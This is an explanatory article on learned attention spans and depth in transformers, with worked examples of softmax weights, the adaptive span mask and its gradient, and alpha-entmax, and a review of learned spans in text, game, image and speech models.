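# Learned attention span and depth in transformers: do they show how much a layer responds to its input?

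## Attention, span, depth and four meanings of "responding to the input"

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. Most current language models are transformers, as are many models for images, speech and games. Designers usually fix a transformer's attention span and depth before training. Attention span is how far back in the sequence a given part of the network can draw information from, and depth is the number of processing steps that every input goes through. Some researchers have instead let training set the span or the depth, mostly to save computation.

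Learned spans and depths may also give clues to what a trained network is doing. Bhargava (2020), in *Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations*, proposed that learned spans help to show how sensitive a layer is to its input. Whether they do depends on which of at least four meanings of "sensitive" is intended, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of how attention works.

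### How attention works

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or (in some studies) single characters. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, in which each encoder layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part then works on each position separately.

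Each of the two parts adds its result to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. This produces a running total of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers add to this total, one layer may contribute a great deal to an answer and another almost nothing. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that contribute materially to an answer by some stated measure, so its total number of layers is only an upper limit on its effective depth.

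The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel (eight per layer in the original design). Each head has trained matrices that turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token in range, which gives each of those tokens a score. A function named the softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

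weight on token r = exp(score of r) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all tokens in range)

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

This example uses the phrase "Maria lost her keys", with "keys" as the current token. The head draws only on earlier tokens, as in the models in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019), and each value is a single number instead of a vector. The arithmetic below uses invented scores and values.

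| Earlier token | Distance back | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| lost | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 |
| her | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2 | −0.18 |

The output is 7.45, and most of it comes from "Maria". If the head could attend to only two earlier tokens, "Maria" would be excluded, the other two weights would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would fall to 2.39. A shorter range removes one token's contribution and increases the weights of the remaining tokens.

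### Context, span and reach

Three distances are easy to confuse. The context is how much input the whole model accepts. The span is how far back a given head can attend. The reach is how far back the head's attention weight actually falls on a particular input.

Models can now accept very long contexts, but a layer's span can be far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and search, accepts 256,000 tokens, but 27 of its 32 layers have a span of just 128, according to *ZGCM-1* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most Gemma 4 models have five short-span layers for every layer that covers the whole context. The 31-billion-parameter version has 50 layers with a span of 1,024 tokens and 10 that cover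 the whole context, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). The designers chose all of these spans rather than having the models learn them in training.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) tests whether a model can retrieve information that lies within its context but outside its span. The model was Mistral 7B v0.1, an older open model with a listed context of 8,192 tokens, in which a sliding window restricts every layer to the latest 4,096. The researchers hid a five-digit key in filler text and asked for it at the end. The model returned the key in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens away. In theory, information can travel further by moving one window per layer, up to about 131,000 tokens over the whole stack, but the model never returned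 a key from outside the window in any of the tests. When the researchers switched the window off without changing the trained weights, the model found the key at every tested position in prompts of 8,000 tokens, which shows that the weights could support a longer reach than the span permitted.

The opposite case, a long span and a short reach, is also common. One measure of reach is the share of a head's weight that falls within a chosen distance. *BOSCH* (2026) calculates this by adding up a head's weights at each distance over many texts, then taking the share inside a window. In the example above, about a third of the weight lies within two tokens of "keys", and the average distance is about 2.6 tokens.

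Attention sinks complicate such measurements. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must assign its full weight even when nothing in range is relevant. Much of that weight often goes to an uninformative position such as the first token, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an attention sink in *Attention Sink in Transformers*. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token's value vector is typically close to zero, so the weight placed there adds almost nothing to the head's output.

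*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend. It excluded sinks because a head attending to a sink 5,000 tokens back would appear to have a very long reach while contributing very little. Each stretch of text was 2,048 tokens long, but half of the remaining attention weight went to the current token, the eight before it and other nearby positions.

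### What training fixes and what each input changes

Training sets the entries of the query, key and value matrices, which then stay the same for every input. The model computes the queries, keys, values, scores and attention weights anew for each input. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes attention weights as input-dependent by definition. Replacing "Maria" with "Nobody" in the example changes the first key, which changes the first score and hence all three weights, but the span is still three tokens.

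A learned span can be static or depend on the input. In the main method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, every head has one trained number, z, which sets how far back the head may attend, through a mask that fades out with distance. After training, z no longer changes, so the span is static. The same paper also tests a dynamic span, in which a small trained function uses the current token's vector to compute a span between zero and a limit, S, chosen by the designer. The function stays fixed after training, but the span it returns can differ from one token to the next.

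Depth can also be either fixed or dependent on the input. An ordinary transformer sends every input through all of its layers, and if its designers permanently remove some layers, every input still goes through all the remaining ones. Other models have a halting gate, a small trained unit whose output after each layer determines whether computation stops there. Some looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, also have halting gates, so one input may get four loops and another twelve.

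### The proposal and four ways to read it

Bhargava studies a model that answers questions about pictures, and writes in the introduction that learned spans offer a way to see "how much sensitive a layer is to an input sequence". Bhargava later adds that spans can help to identify the layers that are "more sensitive to the input sequences encountered during the training process", and also treats the need for a larger span as a sign of a more complex input. The paper does not define sensitivity or measure it separately from the span, so the proposal needs a definition before anyone can test it.

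In the simplest sense, "responding to the input" means that the span or depth itself changes when the input changes. A dynamic span or a halting gate can respond in this way, while a static span is the same for every input.

Responding could also mean that a head's reach changes while its span stays the same, so that its weight may fall on nearby tokens for one input and distant tokens for another. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025) checks for this at every token. It adds up the head's weight on the 112 most recent tokens and on the first 16, which it includes because of attention sinks, and labels the head local for that token if the total passes a threshold such as 60 percent. The label can change from one token to the next. For depth, the equivalent is a change in effective depth with the same number of layers.

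A broader idea is input dependence, which is how much a head's pattern or output on one input differs from its own average over many inputs. The result depends on the kind of average. Hassid and colleagues average by position, computing for example the weight the tenth token usually gives to the ninth. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average by vocabulary, computing the weight a word such as "was" usually gives to "October" when both are present. They use these averages to predict the head's output in a particular context, and call the difference between the predicted and actual outputs the mean-field deviation. Part of the deviation comes from unusual attention weights, and part from tokens whose values differ from their usual ones because of the surrounding text. Suppose the head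 in the example usually gave "Maria", "lost" and "her" weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the three values were the usual ones. The predicted output would be 4.6 against an actual 7.45, and the whole difference would come from the weights.

Sensitivity in the strict sense is about small changes: alter the input slightly and see how far the output moves. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ in a given region,

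‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where f is the layer and the bars measure the size of a difference. A small L means that the output can move only a little. No single L covers every possible input to standard attention, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, because the bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of its vectors. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) therefore works with local constants, each valid for a limited region of inputs. This is already awkward for the proposal. The strict kind of sensitivity can vary from one input to another even in a fully trained layer, and a static span could match it only on average.

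### One invented head

Imagine a head with a static span of 500 tokens that always puts its entire weight on the token just before the current one. The span never changes, and the reach is always one token. The pattern is identical to its average by position on every input. Yet if someone replaces the previous word, the head's output changes completely, because that word's value is all the head passes on. Hassid and colleagues make the same point about whole models: with every pattern frozen at its average, each word's representation still depends on the other words. (The average by vocabulary would give a different verdict on the pattern. It takes no account of word order, so a head that always selects the previous token can deviate from it a good deal.)

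If the span is now dynamic, with 50 tokens on some inputs and 500 on others, it responds to the input. But the output is the same as before, because the one token that matters is in range either way.

The position of the weight can also change with the input. On some inputs all of it might fall two tokens back, and on others half might fall one token back and half three back. The average distance is two tokens in both cases, so a measure of reach based on average distance would be the same, even though the pattern is entirely different.

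The attention pattern can also change without affecting the output. If every token in range has the same value vector, changing the current token may shift weight to other tokens, near or far, but the weighted sum stays the same.

A span of either 50 or 500 is compatible with nearly all of these cases. The open question is which of the four kinds of response, if any, a learned span or depth is relevant to.

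## How a head learns its span, and what the number can mean

Training makes many small changes to a model's numbers, each in the direction that reduces its error. This works only if a small change to a number produces a small change in the error, which isn't the case for a span with a hard cutoff. Distances between tokens are whole numbers, so moving the cutoff from 100.2 to 100.3 changes nothing, while moving it past 101 adds a whole token at once. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore make the span fade out over a short stretch of positions, called the ramp.

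### The mask

The mask uses a head's trained number z to turn each distance x into a factor between 0 and 1:

m_z(x) = min(max((R + z − x) ÷ R, 0), 1)

R is the length of the ramp, which the designer chooses. The factor is 1 up to distance z, then falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at distance z + R. Sukhbaatar and colleagues use R = 32. If z is 100, the formula gives these factors:

| Distance x | (R + z − x) ÷ R | Mask |
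|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 110 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 130 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 140 | −0.25 | 0 |

The head multiplies each token's exp(score) by the token's mask factor before it divides by the total. If s_r is the score of token r and m_r is the mask at its distance, the attention weight is

a_r = m_r · exp(s_r) ÷ (sum of m_q · exp(s_q) over all tokens q up to the span limit)

The weights still sum to one. Multiplying by 0.06 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.8 from the score, so a token near the far end of the ramp can still receive a large weight if its score is high enough. Beyond the ramp, the weight is zero whatever the score.

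The ramp also sets a minimum span. A head with z = 0 can still attend to the 31 tokens before the current one, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues give 32 as the smallest possible span in their models.

### How the output depends on z

The effect of z on a head's output y follows from the quotient rule. The output is a fraction: the top is the sum of m_r · exp(s_r) · value_r, and the bottom, D, is the sum of m_r · exp(s_r). Raising z by a small amount raises the mask by 1/R of that amount for every token on the ramp and leaves it unchanged for all other tokens. The slope of the output is therefore

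dy/dz = (1 ÷ R) · sum over ramp tokens of (exp(s_r) ÷ D) · (value_r − y)

Since exp(s_r) ÷ D equals a_r ÷ m_r, this is the same as

dy/dz = sum over ramp tokens of [a_r ÷ (R · m_r)] · (value_r − y)

Lengthening the span pulls the output towards the values of the tokens on the ramp. A token whose value already equals the output has no effect, and neither does a token with a very low score.

This example uses the same phrase, "Maria lost her keys", and the same invented scores and values, with R set to 2 and z to 1.5. The ramp runs from distance 1.5 to 3.5, so "her" lies fully inside the span, while "lost" and "Maria" are on the ramp.

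| Earlier token | Distance | Mask | Mask × exp(score) | Weight | Value | Part of dy/dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 3 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.378 | 10 | 3.75 |
| lost | 2 | 0.75 | 2.04 | 0.417 | 4 | −0.29 |
| her | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.205 | −2 | 0 |

The output is 5.04 and the slope is 3.46. Raising z from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the output to 5.35, mostly because "Maria" gains weight. The value of "her" is further from the output than either of the other values, but "her" adds nothing to the slope because its mask stays at 1.

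### Where z settles

The model learns z together with its other weights, by minimising

loss = −log P(w_1, …, w_T) + (λ ÷ M) · (sum of z_i over all heads)

The first term is the prediction error, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual text w_1, …, w_T. The second term penalizes long spans. M is the number of heads in each layer, and λ is the span penalty, which the designer chooses. Each extra position in a head's span adds λ ÷ M to the loss, however long the span already is. With eight heads per layer and λ = 0.000002, the main settings of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, each extra position adds 0.00000025, so 1,000 more positions add 0.00025.

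The prediction error depends on z only through the head's output, so its response to z is g · dy/dz, where g is the slope of the error with respect to that output. Training lengthens the span when the tokens on the ramp reduce the error by more than the charge, and shortens it when they reduce the error by less. It stops where the two are equal:

average of −(g · dy/dz) over the training data = λ ÷ M

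If the benefit stays below the penalty as z shrinks, z ends at 0, and if it stays above the penalty as z grows, z ends at the span limit S. *Not All Memories are Created Equal* (Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two forces in a later method that uses the same mask. The prediction task affects a span only where the mask is strictly between 0 and 1, and the penalty shortens spans that contribute little.

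A settled z therefore marks the distance beyond which a little more span would reduce the error, averaged over the training data, by less than it adds to the penalty. A long span is some evidence that a head uses distant tokens, because the penalty would shorten the span if the head gained nothing from them. But an average can hide different patterns. Suppose that one more position of span reduces the error by 0.00000025 on every input for one head, and by 0.00025 on one input in a thousand for another. Both averages equal the penalty for one more position, so the two heads can have the same z, even though the first gains a little from its most distant tokens on every input and the second gains a lot from them on rare inputs.

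The effects of tokens can also cancel across inputs. If the tokens on a ramp lower the error on half of the inputs and raise it by the same amount on the other half, their average benefit is zero, so the penalty shortens the span. This happens even though the head's output responds to those tokens on every input.

How much a head benefits from a long span also depends on what the other heads already provide. If two heads could both retrieve the same distant name, a long span in the second adds little once the first has one. The second head's span would then be short because the first already retrieves the name, and the layer as a whole might still depend heavily on distant tokens.

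### Why the same data can produce different spans

The learned spans depend on the designer's choice of λ. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues raised the span limit to 8,192, z was not growing beyond 4,000, so they cut λ to a quarter. Parker, Kumar and Naderian (2020), in *Adaptive Transformers in RL*, trained an agent to play a game that requires memory, and raised the penalty until the agent's scores stopped improving. The spans they report are the ones learned at that final penalty.

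The form of the penalty also affects the spans a model learns. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) added learned spans to a model that predicts what will happen next in Atari games, and compared a penalty proportional to each span with one proportional to its square, using a coefficient of 0.025 for both. The proportional penalty led to a mixture of very short and very long spans, while the squared penalty led to more moderate ones. This is probably because the squared penalty makes long spans much harder to sustain. The proportional penalty rises by 0.025 per position at any span, while the squared penalty rises at a rate of twice the coefficient times the current span, which is 0.05 per position at a span of 1 and 0.5 at a span of 10.

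The starting value of z can also matter, because a head gets no signal about tokens beyond its ramp. Suppose the only useful token is always 500 positions back and R is 32. If z starts at 0, the mask at distance 500 is 0 and small changes in z don't alter it, so the penalty keeps z at 0. If z starts at 480, the token is on the ramp, with a mask of 0.375. If attending to it reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds, z grows to about 500 and stays there. With the same data and penalty, z can therefore end at 0 or about 500, depending on where it starts.

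Sukhbaatar and colleagues start every z at 0. A head can still learn a long span, as some of theirs did, but only if the positions the ramp passes over on the way reduce the loss by more than the span penalty adds. Spans probably grow more easily on text than in the invented case, since useful tokens in text occur at many distances. A short ramp makes it harder to get past a stretch of unhelpful positions. De Dios Allegue and colleagues list a ramp of only 3, with a span limit of 20.

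Newer designs change both the starting values and the shape of the mask. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) describes Multiscreen, a language model that replaces softmax with a fixed threshold on how closely a query matches a key. Each unit, the equivalent of a head, learns a window w. In every layer, the windows start at different widths, from 2 to 257 tokens. The mask falls smoothly from 1 at the current token to 0.5 halfway across the window and 0 at its edge, so any earlier token within the window that passes the threshold can affect the learned width, but tokens beyond the window still cannot.

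Some learned spans exceed the length of the inputs. Suppose that every input has 20 tokens and z is 100. The largest distance is 19, where the mask is 1, so a small change in z has no effect on any output. The prediction task provides no gradient, and only the penalty moves z. The penalty would shorten the span at a steady rate until the ramp reached the furthest tokens. Without a penalty, z would stay at its starting value. This matters for the model that Bhargava studied, because its inputs are far shorter than its span limit of 1,024. Its values of z also start from random draws, and the paper gives no span penalty.

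The exact size of a very large window means little in the newer models too. In the 4-billion-parameter Multiscreen model, 6 percent of the units learned windows longer than the 4,096-token training sequences, and Nakanishi treats all of these as unlimited when the model is in use. Shimomura and Hotta (2026) apply a similar mask to images in *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition*. They cut each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, so no two are more than about 18 patches apart, and find that windows above about 1,000 impose practically no restriction.

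### What a static span leaves open

A static span is the same for every input, so it cannot respond in the first of the four senses. It is also a poor measure of changes in reach. With z = 100 and R = 32, the mask rules out any weight 140 positions back, but whether the weight falls 1 position back or 90 still depends on the scores. Nakanishi plotted the weights in a small Multiscreen model on a 228-token passage, and in many units a substantial number of tokens inside the learned window had a weight of exactly zero.

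Span length also doesn't determine input dependence, since a head can have a long span and an attention pattern that barely varies. Nor does it determine sensitivity in the strict sense, and a longer span can even go with a weaker response. If a head places all of its weight on one token and that token's value changes by 1, the output changes by 1. If the head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens instead, the same change in one value moves the output by only 0.01. But a longer span can also increase sensitivity, for example by bringing in a distant token whose score changes sharply with small changes in the input.

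Stacking layers also lets text beyond a head's span affect it. If two successive layers both have z = 100 and R = 32, a head in the upper layer can draw on a token 131 positions back, and that token's vector may already contain information that the lower layer took from another 131 positions back. The upper head can therefore respond to a change 262 positions away, twice as far as its own mask allows.

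MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives a mathematical argument that the distance information effectively travels stays on the order of a single window, however many layers there are. Each layer dilutes the information passing through it, and the residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward, make the influence of distant tokens decay exponentially. This fits the earlier test of Mistral 7B, which never retrieved a key from outside its window. A single layer's span is a fair guide to how far back a model can retrieve an exact detail, but a looser guide to everything that can influence the layer.

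### Spans computed from the current token

The dynamic version of the method replaces the constant z with a formula:

z_t = S · σ(v · x_t + b)

Here x_t is the current token's vector as it enters the layer, and the head learns the vector v (separate from the value vectors) and the number b. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−u)), lies between 0 and 1, so the span always lies between 0 and the limit S. Sukhbaatar and colleagues initialize b to −4 so that spans are short at the start of training.

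With S = 1,024, b = −4 and v · x_t = 0, the span is 1,024 × σ(−4), or about 18 positions. If v · x_t rises to 2, the span becomes about 122. At 4, v · x_t and b cancel and the span is 512, and at 8 it is about 1,006. Two tokens in the same text can therefore have very different spans, although v and b are the same for both.

The penalty applies to z_t just as it does to z, and the prediction task still affects v and b only through tokens on the ramp, where the mask is between 0 and 1. Through v, the head can learn whether some feature of the current token's vector predicts that a longer span will be worthwhile. In the lowest layer, this vector represents only the current token, because the model adds position information to the scores instead. Sukhbaatar and colleagues use single characters as tokens, so every letter "e" has the same span in a given head of that layer. In higher layers, x_t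 also includes information from earlier text, so the span can vary with context.

The head computes z_t without using the tokens that the span would let in, so a crucial name 800 positions back can lengthen the span only if some trace of it has already reached x_t through a lower layer. *Not All Memories are Created Equal* instead computes a span for each earlier token from that token itself, and this span sets how long later tokens can attend to that token. In one test, an agent sees a coloured object, walks down a corridor of up to 200 steps and must choose the door of the same colour. The object can have a long span while the steps in between have short ones. A span attached to the current position would have to cover the entire corridor.

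Dynamic spans can also change abruptly. The formula multiplies the sigmoid by S, so in the middle of its range the span changes at a rate of S ÷ 4 per unit of v · x_t. A change of 0.1 in v · x_t then moves the span by about 26 positions when S is 1,024, and by about 400 when S is 16,000. Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues warn that this amplification can dramatically affect a model's behaviour, and for very large values of S they divide the sigmoid's input by R. However, a large jump in the span may leave the output unchanged, as in the earlier example of a span that switches between 50 and 500 tokens.

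### A learned number for sparsity

A head can also learn how many tokens to ignore, wherever they are. Softmax gives every token in range a weight above zero, even if it is tiny. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replace it with a function called α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. For α above 1, the weight of token r is

a_r = max((α − 1) · s_r − τ, 0)^(1 ÷ (α − 1))

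The threshold τ is chosen so that the weights sum to one, so it must be recalculated for each set of scores. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. At α = 2 it is sparsemax, in which the nonzero weights are the scores minus the threshold. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) notes that sparsity increases with α for a given set of scores.

The scores from the "Maria" example show the effect. The second row below uses a set of closer scores, as another sentence might produce.

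| Scores | α = 1 (softmax) | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (sparsemax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |

With a learned α of 1.5 in both cases, the head keeps two tokens in the first and all three in the second. Correia and colleagues found the same effect in a trained translation model, where one head with α = 1.33 was noticeably sparser on one sentence than on another of similar length.

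Each head learns its own α by training a parameter a and setting α = 1 + σ(a), which keeps α between 1 and 2. Like z, α is the same for every input once training ends. Neither gets a training signal from the tokens it excludes, since a token with zero weight generally stays at zero when α changes slightly. But α-entmax excludes different tokens for different inputs, whereas a static span always excludes the same distances, and this may make α less dependent on its starting value. In the translation model, one head's α fell to about 1.3 early in training and later rose to almost 2, and Correia and colleagues conclude that the starting value does not determine how sparse a head becomes.

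A span can only remove tokens from the far end, leaving an unbroken stretch of recent text. α-entmax can keep tokens 3 and 40 positions back while dropping everything between them, but the head must compute the scores before it can determine which tokens to drop. *AdaSplash* (2025) therefore describes the resulting patterns as dynamic and harder to exploit for efficiency than fixed windows.

α also doesn't determine sparsity by itself. Correia and colleagues point out that training can make attention sparser or denser by rescaling the scores. For example, if the query and key matrices halved the first set of scores in the table to 1, 0.5 and 0, a head with α = 1.5 would keep all three tokens instead of two. They therefore also run the trained model on real sentences to measure density, the average share of tokens that receive any weight.

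## Spans read off models trained on text, games, images and speech

The first published learned spans come from small models trained between 2018 and 2020 on text, games, images or speech. A span is easy to read off because it is a trained number, but it is harder to tell whether its length comes from the data, the penalty, the starting value or the rest of the model.

### Text

Sukhbaatar and colleagues worked with models that predict text one character at a time. Useful information in such text can lie thousands of characters back, but attention takes up 82 percent of the computation if every head covers 8,192 characters. They had also found one head in an ordinary transformer that used only recent characters and another that spread its weight evenly over the whole range, so giving both the same span seemed wasteful.

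They trained 12-layer and 24-layer models on two datasets of 100 million characters each, text8 and enwik8. They measured performance in bits per character, which is lower when a model gives the actual next character a higher probability. The table compares their text8 results with those of an earlier fixed-span transformer and of Transformer-XL, which keeps a memory of previous text.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Average span | Bits per character |
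|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fixed-span transformer | 12 | 44 million | 512 | 1.18 |
| Learned spans | 12 | 38 million | 314 | 1.11 |
| Transformer-XL | 24 | 277 million | 3,800 | 1.08 |
| Learned spans | 24 | 209 million | 245 | 1.07 |

Both models with learned spans had a span limit of 8,192, and on average their heads used only a small part of it. The models in the table differ in ways other than their spans, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the spans. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained their small model with fixed spans. The fixed-span and learned-span versions both improved as the limit rose, but the learned-span version improved more and needed up to 70 percent less computation.

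A typical head's span may be far from the average of 314 characters. The 12-layer model has 96 heads, and the average would be the same if seven had spans of 3,900 and the other 89 had the minimum of 32. In a similar model with a limit of 4,096, every head in the lowest five layers was at the minimum, which is about six English words, while a few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters. Spans tended to lengthen towards the top, though not steadily from one layer to the next.

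Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that lower layers don't really need a long span "in this particular task". This is plausible for the lowest layer, where each vector represents a single character and a letter from 2,000 positions back is rarely informative by itself. Vectors in higher layers can represent words or topics, which are more useful at a distance. But every span started at its minimum, so some spans in the lower layers may never have grown past a stretch of unhelpful characters.

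The spans also depended on the settings. On the same dataset, a model with a limit of 1,024 and the original penalty had an average span of 123. The average rose to 314 when the researchers both raised the limit and lowered the penalty, so neither average is a fixed property of English text. The paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether the same heads or layers would have the long spans if training started from different random weights.

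These spans are a poor guide to which layers respond most to the input. The lowest five layers all have the same span, so they cannot be ranked by span. Bhargava nevertheless took the idea that heads need different amounts of context for different tasks and applied it to a model that handles both images and text.

### Games

Parker and colleagues used a memory game in which the agent starts in a room with an object and a teleportation pad. The pad takes it to a second room, where it must choose the object that doesn't match the one in the first room. The agent's transformer had three layers with learned spans. The researchers expected the early layers to cover the last few moments, which would help the agent work out where it was, and some higher layers to have spans that reached back to the first object.

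The longest spans in the three layers were 33, 2 and 2 time steps. The agent's return, or total reward per episode, averaged 8.84 over the last 100 episodes, compared with 7.17 for a similar agent with fixed spans. Parker and colleagues suspect that the upper layers had tiny spans because playing the game didn't require those layers at all. They suggest that the model had in effect learned from the penalty how many attention layers were necessary.

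A direct test would be to train a one-layer agent on the same game, but the paper reports no such run. It does compare fixed-span agents with one and three layers on Pong, where their scores were close (16.92 and 17.62), but Pong needs little memory, so the comparison can't settle how many layers the memory game requires. A layer with a span of 2 also keeps its feed-forward part, which can still change the agent's decision. The short spans show only that longer attention in those layers didn't help enough to outweigh the penalty.

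The difference in returns is also hard to attribute to the spans. The agent with learned spans had a memory of 400 steps and the fixed-span agent had 200, but the three longest learned spans add up to only 37 steps. By the end of training, then, the better agent's higher returns did not come from looking further back. The larger memory may have helped earlier in training, the shorter spans may have made learning easier, or the difference may be due to chance. Both agents trained for only 6 million frames, whereas the work that introduced the fixed-span design used 10 billion.

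Parker and colleagues got the spans of 33, 2 and 2 with their final penalty coefficient of 0.025. A weaker penalty would probably have left longer spans. Their coefficient is 12,500 times the main one in the text study, but the two training losses are on different scales, so this doesn't make the pressure on spans 12,500 times as strong.

De Dios Allegue and colleagues used the coefficient of 0.025 from Parker and colleagues in an Atari agent with a two-layer transformer. They trained the agent on 26 games, with five runs per game, and reported scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The mean score was 0.095 with learned spans and 0.13 for the ordinary version, while the median was 0.05 for both. Results varied widely by game. Learned spans raised the raw score in Kung Fu Master from 2,019 to 8,547 and lowered it in Pong from −14.5 to −19.6.

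In Pong, the spans "drift inconsistently across heads and layers", even though all of them started at 6. Some became very short, and others grew far beyond what the researchers believe the game requires. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a single set of spans. But the study isn't a direct replication of the earlier one, because the game, the model and the loss are all different. The new agent also has a context of only four time steps, so a long span may often have covered no more than a shorter one.

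In four of the games, the researchers varied the form of the penalty, trying a cap on the longest span as well as the proportional and squared penalties. The cap produced purely short-term attention and worked best in games where only recent events matter, while the squared penalty did best overall. Someone looking only at the spans could therefore conclude that the same game needs short, moderate or mixed memory, depending on the penalty.

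They also tested a smooth alternative to the span, in which each head learns a preferred distance and a width around it. This raised the mean score to 0.23. In Pong, the preferred distances stayed close to their starting value of 6, and the researchers take that value to be a good match for the game. This is weak evidence about what Pong requires, because agents that started at 2 scored about as well as those that started at 6 (−6.9 and −7.9, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.0). The distances may have stayed near 6 because the score hardly depends on them.

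### Images

Parker, Kumar and Roussy (2020), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Computer Vision*, extended the mask to two dimensions. Each position in the image attends to a square around it, called a kernel, and each head learns the square's size. They compared this with fixed 5-by-5 attention kernels and with convolution, an older method that combines neighbouring pixels using fixed trained weights. The tests used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories.

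| Model size | Learned kernels | Fixed attention kernels | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| Medium | 68.2% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Large | 68.7% | 70.6% | 78.3% |

Learned kernels gave slightly better accuracy than fixed ones in the small model and worse accuracy in the other two. Parker and colleagues note that they had less computing power to tune the models with learned kernels, so the comparison may understate how well those models can perform.

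In the medium model, the largest kernels in the four layers were 7, 7, 5 and 5 positions wide. These widths are only weak evidence that the early layers need more context than the later ones. The kernel's width is 2 × (z + R) + 1, and the researchers set the ramp R to 2, so a width of 5 corresponds to z = 0 and a width of 7 to z = 1. If z cannot fall below zero, as in the text models, the last two layers were at the minimum and the first two were only one step above it. This contrast is much smaller than the one between 32 and several thousand characters.

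The network also shrinks the image as it goes deeper, so one position in a later layer corresponds to a larger area of the original picture. At half the original resolution, for example, a 5-wide kernel spans about 10 original pixels, more than a 7-wide kernel at full resolution. The later layers may therefore draw on as much of the picture as the early ones, or more. The learned sizes were also not the best ones for this task, since fixed 5-wide kernels in every layer gave higher accuracy.

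### Speech

Speech recognition needs both short and long context. A single sound lasts only a moment, but a speaker's voice and the recording conditions affect the whole utterance. Sperber, Niehues and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models*, let each head learn how quickly its attention should fade with distance. The input is a series of frames, which are short slices of sound, and the head multiplies exp(score) for a frame at distance d by

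exp(−d² ÷ (2σ²))

The trained number σ plays a similar role to z, but the factor never reaches zero. A frame ten steps away keeps about 0.4 percent of its exp(score) if the variance σ² is 9, and about 61 percent if σ² is 100.

Sperber and colleagues used two attention layers followed by recurrent layers, which read the sequence in order, and trained the model on 200 hours of TED talks. Without the distance factor, the model got 17.48 percent of words wrong on the test set. With a learned variance that started at 9, the error rate was 16.96 percent, and with one that started at 100, it was 15.89 percent. Raising the starting value from 9 to 100 reduced the error rate more than adding the learned variance at 9 did. A fixed window of five steps gave 16.17 percent.

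When training started from the larger variance, heads in the first layer developed a mixture of narrow and wide ranges, while those in the second layer stayed wide. Sperber and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that higher layers work on a larger scale, but they describe no penalty for wide attention. Without one, training would have done little to narrow a head whose width hardly affected the error, so the second layer may not have needed its long range. The text models were instead biased toward short spans, because their spans started short and training penalized every increase.

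In the same study, the researchers also examined what the first-layer heads attended to. They retrained the model to recognise individual speech sounds and correlated those sounds with the attention that each frame received, leaving out four sounds that didn't fit the categories. One head favoured hissing sounds such as "s", and another favoured silence. This is direct evidence that where a head attends depends on what the speaker says, which σ could not have shown.

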